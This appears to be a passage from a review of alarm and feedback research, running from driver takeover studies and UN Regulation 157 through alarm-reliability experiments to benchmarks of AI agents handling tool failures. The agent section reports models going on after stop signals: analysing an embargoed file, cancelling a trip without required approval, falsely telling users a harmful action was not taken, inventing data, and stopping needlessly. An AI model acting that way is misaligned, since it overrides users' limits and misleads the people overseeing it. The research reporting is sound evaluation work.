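Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, and a budget based on the average leaves many of them short. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow the lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that researchers often use for response times. Suppose also that drivers need 4 seconds for the manoeuvre itself. (In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, 4 seconds was the smallest margin that kept collisions within a preset limit.)

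With a 7-second warning, the average driver has exactly 4 seconds left after taking over, but about 41% of drivers have less. A 10-second warning reduces that share to about 4%, and a 15-second warning to roughly one driver in 700, assuming the extra time doesn't slow anyone down. The first three added seconds raise the average driver's margin from 4 seconds to 7, but they mostly benefit slower drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers much more.

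### From the simulator to a test track

Volunteers in a simulator know that they are safe and that something is likely to happen within the hour. The request to take over nearly always comes and is nearly always right, so these experiments reveal little about drivers who have had many false alarms, or about failures that the car never detects. They also can't measure how many crashes a warning prevents on real roads.

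Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. This is less than half the average in the 129 studies, but the difference is hard to interpret because the drivers in the real cars were probably trained testers who were already watching the road.

Pipkorn and colleagues ran their experiment on a test track near Gothenburg. The 33 participants in the two automated groups, all Volvo employees, believed their Volvo was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat was steering it. After half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car 3 seconds away. One group had been asked to take over 9 seconds before the balloon car, and the other 18 seconds before it. Drivers had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to switch the automation off. Another 15 people steered for themselves,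 with adaptive cruise control managing the speed, and received no warning.

Nobody crashed. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to get a hand on the wheel, whichever warning they had. They switched the automation off after 4.4 seconds with the late request and 5.0 with the early one, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the rule of 0.27 seconds per extra second of warning, the difference should have been 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues think the rule holds mainly when drivers are responding to a visible hazard. Here the hazard was still hidden, so drivers responded to the request itself and had nearly all the extra time left to watch the road.

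Drivers with the early request began steering 3.2 seconds before they reached the balloon car, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the late request and 2.8 for those with cruise control. Twelve of the 16 drivers with the early request said they had noticed the balloon car before the car ahead moved, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late request. The track's layout helped them, because the balloon car was briefly visible from the crest of a hill, about 11 to 8 seconds away, and was nearly out of view again by the time the late request sounded. The early request might have helped less on a road without that crest.

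Three drivers in the early group needed 10 seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two fumbled the buttons, and the third had a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues believe that with the late request these three would probably have reacted too late or crashed. They were one in eleven of all the drivers who received a request, and the mean of 5 seconds does not show how slow they were.

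In an earlier experiment with nearly the same scenario, by Victor and colleagues (2018), about a third of the drivers crashed after supervising a car that steered almost perfectly and gave no warning before the hazard. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it, even though the researchers had explained its limits beforehand. The takeover request may not explain all of the difference, because the cruise-control drivers also avoided the balloon car without a warning, perhaps partly because they were already steering.

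### More automation, slower recovery

The comparison with cruise control suggests that people recover better when they have kept part of the job. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues confirmed that more automation improves routine performance but harms *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people perform after the automation fails. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder. The meta-analysis also found that more automation reduces workload.

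Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students perform a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the system highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether each pair would conflict by coming too close. For the other half, the system found and resolved conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts and did not alert the students.

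Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they caught about as many of them. A delay that long would be far too long in a car at motorway speed. The figure doesn't transfer directly to driving, however, because no alert announced the failures and the students had to discover them. The delay is still informative, because a takeover request removes much of the work of noticing a failure, and noticing may be what suffers most when people have had nothing to decide for half an hour.

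Students in both groups were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they had just reported a higher workload than usual for them. Unusual fatigue had a clear effect only with the less automated system. The effects of trust were less consistent. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which used only the more automated system, students whose trust had risen reacted more slowly to failures. In the 2025 study, rising trust made no clear difference with that system, but students using the less automated one caught more of the missed conflicts when their trust had risen.

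### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane without supervision on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it must issue a request and make it more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

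Ten seconds is longer than the 7 that many simulator studies allow and nearly four times the average takeover time. In the BMW simulator, a driver who did nothing for 7 seconds hit the wreck, but under the regulation the car keeps driving while it waits, has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, and stops if the driver hasn't taken over by the end of the period. The three slow drivers in Gothenburg would have found their car braking, which is much better than a crash, though a car that can't change lanes may stop in live traffic.

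For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop first if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres before the event, which allows 10 seconds to wait for the driver and 9 seconds to brake. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling off a truck, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the driver may get less than 10 seconds of warning.

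The regulation also addresses some causes of slow takeovers. The car must check that the driver is awake and in a suitable position, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. A driver with both feet on the seat should fail that check. Built-in screens must stop showing films or games once the request begins, but a handheld phone stays on, and Zhang and colleagues linked handheld devices to slower takeovers.

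The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023, but the 10-second wait has stayed the same, so the car can now travel up to 361 metres in that time instead of 167. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of amendments, lists four later supplements, and none of their summaries mentions a change to the wait. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a fifth supplement, scheduled for a vote that month, which would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one, including its 10-second wait.

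## Laboratory studies: how reliable an alarm must be and what form it should take

In most driving simulators, the takeover request is nearly always right. Workplace alarms are wrong much more often, and the people who hear them usually have other things to do. Laboratory experiments can vary how often an alarm is wrong, or whether it comes as a light, a message or a vibration, and measure how people respond. Many use students and simple tasks, with far more faults than a real workplace would have.

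### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. For example, a control-room operator shows compliance by checking the valve at every alarm and reliance by continuing with paperwork because no alarm has sounded.

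The two should depend on different errors. False alarms lower the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value), which is what matters to someone deciding whether to act on one. Misses lower the share of silences that are right, which matters to someone deciding whether to look away. Suppose two alarms each monitor 100 cases, 20 of which are faults, and each makes ten errors:

| Errors | Correct overall | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
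|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 misses | 90% | 100% | 89% |

An operator with the first alarm has good reason to doubt it when it sounds but can safely ignore the machine the rest of the time. An operator with the second should respond every time it sounds but also has to keep checking the machine when it is silent.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this prediction with a simulated drone. Participants flew a series of mission legs while searching for targets and watching for system failures, with an automated aid to help them spot the failures. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. The second result would make sense if people who can't rely on the aid to catch every failure spend more of their attention on the gauges.

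Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also tracked where people looked. They compared a group with no aid, a group with a perfect aid, and two groups with 60% reliable aids, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The eye movements were consistent with the same account.

In several later experiments, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. One possible reason is that operators usually notice a false alarm but may never learn of a miss, so false alarms do more to lower their opinion of the whole system. If so, designers who set thresholds very low to avoid misses may lose some of the reliance they hoped to gain.

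Even people who know how often an alarm is right may respond to it badly. Suppose 60% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true one does as much harm as acting on a false one. Someone who acts on every alarm makes the right choice 60% of the time. Many people instead act on about 60% of the alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. If they can't tell the true alarms from the false ones, they make the right choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

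### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to help. People with a less reliable aid tended to do worse than people with no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the threshold as 70 to 75%.

The figure is a rough average, and the crossover should depend on, among other things, how well people do alone. Someone who is right 60% of the time would gain by copying an aid that is right 70% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from it.

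A bigger problem is that overall reliability means little when failures are rare. In the theory section's hypothetical example, one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor is right in 95% of runs, yet 98% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of runs. Both monitors far exceed 70% reliability, so although the estimate is a reasonable warning about aids for laboratory tasks with common faults, it can't serve as a standard for alarms about rare failures.

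### Worse than the alarm alone

A person and an alarm together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer measured this with 80 students in the quality-control task described earlier. The students judged each product by the lengths of bars in a picture, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

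Wiczorek and Meyer report results as d′. The table converts these to the share of correct decisions, assuming no bias towards either answer. The last column shows what a student could achieve by using the aid perfectly, if the aid's errors were independent of the student's own.

| Aid alone | Students alone | With the aid | With the aid and feedback | Best possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% | 92% |
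| 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% | 84% |

Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, although they could have reached 90% by copying every recommendation. Feedback brought them close to 90%. With the weak aid, students did slightly but significantly worse than alone, and feedback made no difference. Every student worked alone first and then completed 200 trials with the aid, so tiredness may explain part of this drop.

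Wiczorek and Meyer think the students should have ignored the weak aid. That advice is right if the aid tends to go wrong on the same products as the student. If the errors are independent, even an aid that is right 70% of the time carries some information, and a perfect user would improve from 81% to 84%. Under that assumption, the harm comes from giving the aid too much weight, or weight in the wrong cases, and no fixed level of reliability separates useful aids from harmful ones.

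Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students neglected the good aid because people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they ought to contribute, whether or not their contribution helps. They compare this with research on human advice, in which even experts accepted about 20% of what novices told them, and novices took no more than 40% of the advice on offer. Overconfidence seems a weaker explanation. Before using the good aid, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the aid at 3.4, although the aid was clearly better. But the more confident students did not use the aid less, and feedback increased students' use of it without changing their trust ratings.

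People also underused a better aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a d′ of 3 (about 93% correct in a balanced task) and estimated its certainty with each judgement. People combined this information with their own so poorly that they performed close to the level of the least efficient models in the comparison. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently.

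Zhang and colleagues tested whether an aid makes people faster or more accurate than they are alone. In each of two experiments, 36 students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, while a cartoon figure above it suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than guessing. When each aid had its own session, students were slower with the 50% aid than alone, and the 82% aid made no clear difference to their speed. When the researchers mixed the two aids and the unaided trials at random, students were fastest without any aid. The 82% aid still made them more accurate on difficult shapes, though not on easy ones.

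These results fit the view that people find it hard to benefit from an imperfect aid. They don't show that people do worse than the aid alone, because Zhang and colleagues compared aided students only with unaided ones. They also count against a sharp crossover at 70%, since a worthless aid slowed students down but didn't make them less accurate. The analysis covered only answers given within 1.5 seconds, so the delays would hardly matter to an operator with minutes to act.

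The experiment may understate the harm from trusting an aid too much. Students made more mistakes when the good aid was wrong than when the coin-toss aid was wrong, probably because they looked less carefully at the shape. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the good aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign that the students weren't engaged, but students who followed the aid too closely would also have scored this low.

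### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a near-certain fault looks the same as a doubtful one. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed *likelihood alarms*, which also indicate how probable the fault is. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, gives the example of a system that reports a failure as possible, probable or certain. Sorkin and his colleagues tested the idea, using colours or synthetic speech, on only four people, who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers indicated a signal. Likelihood alarms improved performance on both tasks, but they outperformed ordinary alarms only when the workload was high.

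In a larger test, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had 60 people run a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while deciding which containers of product needed repair. An ordinary alarm system showed a red light for each of the 68 containers it flagged. A graded system also flagged 68 containers, but showed red for only 16 of them (14 were faulty) and amber for the other 52. Half the participants could also inspect a container before deciding. The table shows how people responded to each kind of light.

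| | Red, ordinary system | Red, graded system | Amber, graded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when inspection was impossible | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without inspection, when it was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Inspected first, when possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded system completed more orders whether or not they could inspect, and they made fewer wrong repair decisions when they could not. When inspection was possible, both groups made equally few errors, because people with the ordinary system took the time to inspect nearly everything.

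With graded alarms, people still neglected alarms, but mainly the amber ones. They ignored 69% of amber lights when they couldn't inspect, so a real fault that produced an amber light was less likely to be repaired than under the ordinary system. Graded alarms therefore suit operators who can check the doubtful cases. In this experiment, people checked by counting 15 or 16 marks in a picture, which showed for certain whether there was a fault. Checking a real plant is usually slower and may leave some doubt.

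More alarm levels may help further. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels, more with three, and the most with an ordinary two-level system. But in the benchmarking experiment, results were poor with the highly accurate aid even though it gave its certainty every time, which suggests that people need more than a probability to use an alarm well.

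### Vibration for unexpected changes

An alarm also has to be noticed, which is hard when it is one of many lights on a display. Aircraft autopilots sometimes change mode without a command from the pilot, for example in response to a sensor reading. The display usually shows the change in small text, which a pilot sees only by looking directly at it.

In 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested vibration as an alternative by asking 21 flight instructors to fly a simulator and report such changes. One group had only the normal visual indications, another felt a vibration from a small device on the wrist, and a third had both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the group with only visual indications noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two noticed nearly all of them. For one event, pilots with the wrist device responded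 in about two seconds, compared with five for those with visual indications. For most other events, they were about one second faster.

The advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest. Sarter also reports that the vibrations did not make pilots worse at keeping to the flight path or spotting other aircraft. The device vibrated on the inside or outside of the wrist to distinguish two kinds of change, and pilots confused the two only 7 times in 168. In a separate experiment, Nikolic and Sarter tried brighter indications and a strip of light at the edge of the pilot's vision. These helped too, but under heavy workload pilots still missed a considerable number of changes.

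Each group had seven pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though a gap between 83% and nearly 100% would matter in a cockpit. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using, and the shaking of a real aircraft could mask the vibration. Vibration may also work less well if designers use it for many purposes. Pilots can tell two messages apart by where on the wrist they feel the vibration, but they still need a display to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

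An alert that reliably gets attention also interrupts whatever the operator is doing. Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane that compared ways to time interruptions. Immediate interruptions got prompt attention but caused more errors in the interrupted task. Letting people choose when to respond gave the best accuracy on continuous tasks but risked late responses. Operators have little of that choice when an alert requires a quick response.

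### Displays and filters in the control room

In nuclear control rooms, a single disturbance can set off so many alarms that operators can't find the important ones. Designers can arrange the alarms differently or filter out those that add no information. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tested both approaches for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000).

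Six two-person crews of professional operators worked in a full simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew handled 16 scenarios, an easier and a harder one with each of eight alarm designs. The displays used tiles that lit up in fixed positions, tiles combined with a list of messages, or alarms built into diagrams of the plant. Filtering removed no alarms, about half of them (nuisance alarms), or about three-quarters (nuisance and redundant alarms). Depending on the design, crews could call up the filtered alarms or see them on a separate low-priority screen.

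The crews detected every disturbance and handled it effectively, and the alarm design had few significant effects on the state of the plant, the crews' work, their awareness of the situation or their workload. Most of those effects depended on how complex the scenario was. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that flaws in the experiment had not hidden larger differences. They thought all the designs were good and that the operators had plenty of other information and changed how they searched for it to suit each display.

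That explanation is plausible, but with only six crews the experiment could have missed moderate differences, and because every crew succeeded, a better design had little room to show an advantage. O'Hara and colleagues deliberately left out bad designs. The null result therefore suggests that skilled operators can work around differences between good alarm systems, but it isn't evidence that they could work around the flaws of a poor one.

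The operators wanted the maximum filtering and identified no important information that it had removed in any of the 16 scenarios. They preferred to call up filtered-out alarms on request, because a separate low-priority screen might distract them or they might read it by mistake. They found fixed tiles best early in a disturbance, when they needed to see quickly what was wrong and where. Message lists were more useful later, for working out the order of events, but operators gave up on them when there were many alarms, especially if they had to scroll.

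An earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues in 1985 also found little effect on performance. Seven two-person crews used three systems in 12 simulated scenarios: an unfiltered text display, a text display with about half the alarms filtered out, and a filtered display with diagrams. Crews did not differ significantly across the systems in how well they diagnosed the problem or in the actions they took, although they detected problems faster with text than with diagrams. Because the diagrams came only with filtering, the experiment couldn't fully separate the two effects.

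The number of alarms does seem to matter once it gets high enough. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students did almost equally well at rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse at 20. An industry guideline had called ten in ten minutes "very likely to be unacceptable". Grouping the alarms by priority improved the students' performance by about 40%. This was a much larger benefit than the nuclear crews got from any display, perhaps because the students were less skilled.

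A crew can also perform well while under stress that a simulator session does not capture. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, interviewed 25 operators at Chinese nuclear plants with modern reactors. The operators still named frequent alarms, large bursts of alarms and nuisance alarms as sources of stress, along with night shifts and long hours.

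## Tests of AI agents: noticing the results of their own actions

The nuclear crews had plenty of information about their plant besides the alarms. But an AI agent often has only what its last tool call returned, so a late or missing signal can leave it with very little information.

An agent repeatedly observes by taking a screenshot or reading a tool's result, decides what to do, acts, and waits for the action to take effect. Feedback arrives late if the screen changes while the agent is reasoning about an old screenshot. It is missing if a tool returns a wrong value without an error message, and misleading if, for example, an error looks temporary but retrying will never help. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for testing and training agents, models nine ways a tool can fail. Six produce a visible error, such as a timeout or a refused login. The other three return incomplete, outdated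 or wrong data without any warning.

### Watching between screenshots

Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually can't see what happens between screenshots. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of the gap between looking and acting on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which averaged 6.5 seconds. After acting, most agents wait for a fixed time, from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official scripts. No fixed time suits every action. In one set of runs, half the screens settled within 1.2 seconds, but one in a hundred took about 16 seconds or more.

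Su and colleagues built NightWatch, which checks the screen for changes ten times a second. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters, the watcher, then answers set questions about the screen, such as whether a dialog has appeared, by giving a probability. It never chooses what the agent does. Fixed rules turn its answers into three interventions:

- Interrupt the agent's reasoning if the chance of a new dialog, error message or page is at least 50%. The agent starts the step again from the current screen.
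- Cancel an action just before it runs if there is at least an 80% chance that its target has gone or changed, that something covers it, or that a new dialog has opened.
- Wake the agent after an action once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, provided the watcher is at least 99% sure that the screen has settled and less than 50% sure that it is still loading.

The last rule needs a model because a page can pause halfway through loading. Su and colleagues trained the watcher on recordings, labelling a screen as settled only if nothing changed in the following second. Their validation test used moments 0.3 seconds after actions that had not visibly changed the screen. The watcher recognised 183 of 196 settled screens and would have woken the agent too early at one of the 201 other moments.

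In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole and took almost five seconds to produce a click. By then the mole had moved. NightWatch cancelled the click and gave the agent a new screenshot, and the agent hit the mole in its new hole. The agent solved this task in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

Su and colleagues tested a large and a small agent on 100 OSWorld tasks and on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages change while the agent works. Each agent attempted every task three times.

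| | Large agent | Large agent with NightWatch | Small agent | Small agent with NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: success | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| OSWorld: time per task outside reasoning | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
| OSWorld: total time per task | 666 s | 615 s | 702 s | 625 s |
| DynaCU-Bench: success | 39.5% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

On OSWorld, the differences in success are within the normal variation between runs. NightWatch's headline figure is a 33% cut in the time the large agent spent outside reasoning, but total time fell by only 8%, because reasoning takes up most of each task. Most of the saving came from waking the agent sooner. NightWatch had few bad clicks to prevent, because even without it, the spot the agent was about to act on had changed in only 1.2% of cases.

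On DynaCU-Bench, the large agent's gain of 4.7 points is seven more successes in 147 runs, or about one standard deviation. When Su and colleagues reproduced the ordinary agent's two-second wait in their own controller, the agent succeeded in 33.3% of runs instead of 39.5%, a bigger difference than the one NightWatch made. The evidence that the cancelling rule works is stronger. The target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions without the rule and 3.6% with it.

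Comparisons with other watchers fit the theory of false alarms and delay. PUSV, an earlier method, cancels a click whenever enough pixels have changed, even if the change is only a harmless refresh. The large agent succeeded in 33.3% of runs with PUSV, fewer than with no watcher. A watcher more than 30 times as large as NightWatch's took 7.6 seconds to answer, so many of its answers would have been out of date.

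NightWatch can't speed up the agent's reasoning. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the large agent failed every time, with or without NightWatch. It needed about nine seconds of reasoning per action on those tasks, and the screen often changed again before the agent finished.

### Errors without an error message

An agent that checks at the right moment can still receive a wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected one fault into each multi-step task, such as booking travel or trading shares, and recorded whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. Three types of fault (a timeout, a tool that had disappeared and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

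Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Even 58.8% overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. The agents detected the three kinds of error message at almost identical rates, although each kind required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to the presence of an error message than to the content of what a tool returns.

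Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, recovered about as often as ordinary models from the same families. They noticed fewer faults (by 9.3 points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points). The models tested were small or older, including DeepSeek-R1, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) as when they did not (55.7%). This comparison mixes different kinds of fault, and agents often missed wrong values, which were among the easier faults to recover from. Among faults of the same kind, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the fault, partly because some models were better at both noticing and recovering. The measure of recovery is also lenient. It compares only the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run, so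 an agent that read a wrong balance and passed it on to the user could still count as recovered.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ToolMaze, a benchmark in which the result of one tool often feeds into the next. They compared temporary faults, which affect only the first call, with permanent ones. They also ran every model with a prompt that warned it about tool failures. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

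| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet with warning prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Error message, temporary | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong value, temporary | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong value, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Without the prompt, Sonnet completed 6% of the tasks in which a tool temporarily returned a wrong value, compared with 49% when the same kind of temporary fault came with an error message. Calling the tool again would have returned the right value, but without an error message the agents had no reason to try again.

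The warning prompt helped both models a lot, whereas an instruction to check each result made no difference in Kraishan's experiment. Kraishan tested the instruction on only one pair of models. The types of fault may also explain the difference. ToolMaze's wrong values include impossible ones, such as a negative stock count, which an agent can recognise if it looks. A price that is 30% too high looks normal unless the agent has something to compare it with.

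### Receiving the signal and going on

In 1,637 runs of 17 models, *AgentAbstain* found that agents often continued after receiving a reason to stop. The reason was a necessary tool that kept failing, two sources that contradicted each other, or a new risk, such as a legal hold on a file the agent was supposed to delete.

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 62.6% |
| It received the signal and went on | 27.6% |
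| It never received the signal | 8.6% |
| It acted before the signal could appear | 1.2% |

Delivering the signal more reliably would raise the share of agents that stopped by less than getting agents to stop whenever they received it. Of the agents that received the signal and either stopped or went on, 69% stopped. If every agent received the signal in time and the remaining agents behaved the same way, the overall share that stopped would rise from 62.6% to about 69%. If instead agents always stopped when they received the signal, and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 90%.

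The stronger models already receive the signal in nearly all runs. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach it in 1% of runs but continued after receiving it in 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3% and 28%. Several other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't look far enough to reach the signal in more than 8% of runs, so they would gain more from better delivery.

*AgentAbstain* describes the failures as mostly about compliance, not awareness. The data don't support a claim that strong, because the paper counts a signal as "received" if it appeared anywhere in a tool's output. In one task, a pedestrian's location records put them in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models examined pointed out that this was impossible, and several relied on a checking tool that compared only the times. These agents received the signal by the paper's definition but probably never recognised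 it.

In other cases the agent clearly recognised the problem. GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. In another task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip without approval from a verification tool, which was broken. GPT-5 refused to cancel after four calls to the tool all returned errors. GPT-5.5 got errors on all five of its calls and cancelled the trip anyway, so clearer error messages would hardly have helped.

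Telling agents to be careful, like lowering an alarm threshold, increases both correct and needless stops. *AgentAbstain* reran its whole benchmark, including tasks with problems visible from the start, with a strict instruction to stop and ask whenever a request or tool result looked wrong. Gemini 3 Flash then stopped correctly in 75% of the tasks where it should, up from 44%, while its needless stops rose from 5% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, increased its correct stops from 79% to 93% and its needless stops from 19% to 41%. Its ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, measured as d′, hardly changed.

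An agent that stops also needs to tell the user why. Across all the tasks where agents should have stopped, they held back from the harmful action without saying why in 17.8% of runs, which leaves the user with a stalled job. In 2.6% of runs, the agent took the harmful action and then told the user that it had not, so the user would have had no reason to check.

### Designing feedback for agents

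Designers can change the information an agent receives without changing the agent. SWE-agent, a 2024 system for coding agents, rejected faulty edits immediately, so the agent could correct them before building on them. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites it as evidence that interface design affects how often an agent succeeds. Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran experiments on what a warning about a suspicious tool result should contain.

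Their program learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always above zero. When a result breaks a rule, the program passes the result to the agent with a note that identifies the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, such as another source of the same data. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with wrong values, the notes raised the share that four models completed from 10.9% to 28.1%.

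The list of tools accounted for the gain. Agents given notes without the list did no better than agents given no note, and adding the list back restored the benefit. A general caution worked as well as an exact diagnosis, and the timing of the note made no detectable difference. Agents apparently needed a way to continue more than an explanation of the problem. However, the experiment counted only completed tasks, so an agent that heeded a warning without the list and stopped safely would still have been scored as a failure.

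The notes can also be wrong. The detector flagged 80% of wrong values, but also 1.4% of correct results. The hardest ToolMaze tasks take about 11 tool calls, so if the errors are independent, roughly one in seven runs without faults would receive at least one false warning. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults that were based on real incidents and not covered by the rules, the detection rate fell to 46% and the notes no longer helped agents complete more tasks.

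Even a correct message can have different effects depending on where it appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on errors that each called for one of three responses. An agent should retry after a dropped connection, correct the call if a required field was empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacked permission. When the error appeared only in the tool's output, as it normally does, five of six models retried after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one never did.

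Woo and colleagues then added a sentence identifying the type of error and what to do about it. They also repeated the error in a new message after the failed call, where a user's message would normally appear. At points taken from real coding sessions, these changes raised the share of correct next actions from 21% to 56% for one model and from 23% to 58% for another. These scores measure how well the models followed the advice, not whether they could have diagnosed the error themselves.

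Deleting the failed call from the conversation made Llama models less likely to stop when they lacked permission. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in only 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the advice to the user's earlier message. It stopped in 100% when they left the call in place and put the same advice in a new message. Most other models showed little difference between the last two arrangements. Woo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gumaan on very small models, in which a record of a failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. An automatically written description of the failure removed about three-quarters of that increase. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats.

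Panthi and Abdelfattah found no advantage in changing where their notes appeared. Their models were probably larger, and their notes already offered tools for recovery, so placement may matter less when the message is useful enough.

Giving the right advice depends on knowing what went wrong. Woo and colleagues built a program that classified errors from their wording. On ToolMaze, it gave the right advice for 30% of visible errors, the wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest, yet it still raised success by 14 points for smaller models and 11 for larger ones. A version given the exact type of every fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points, even though its advice appeared in the tool's output, where advice had been less effective in the earlier tests.

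The tool is usually the best source of information about the type of fault, but few tools report it. In an audit by Mehan, which Woo and colleagues also describe, tools marked 18 of 21 deliberate failures as errors but never gave a cause or remedy in a standard machine-readable field.

In a small test, the program also made a coding agent less likely to invent data. In twelve runs, the agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the program, it made one request and reported the problem every time. Without the program, one model averaged 7.7 requests per run and wrote a file of invented data in a third of its runs, while the other invented data in half of its runs. With only six tasks per model, these rates are rough, but an invented file is particularly harmful because it hides the failure from the user.

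Advice to retry can cause damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that follows the advice will pay twice. Woo and colleagues used only read-only tools in their controlled tests and did not measure this risk. They recommend giving the advice only for calls that are safe to repeat. For any other call, they recommend that the software running the agent check whether the first attempt succeeded before repeating it.

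## Tests of automatic monitors that raise alarms on AI agents

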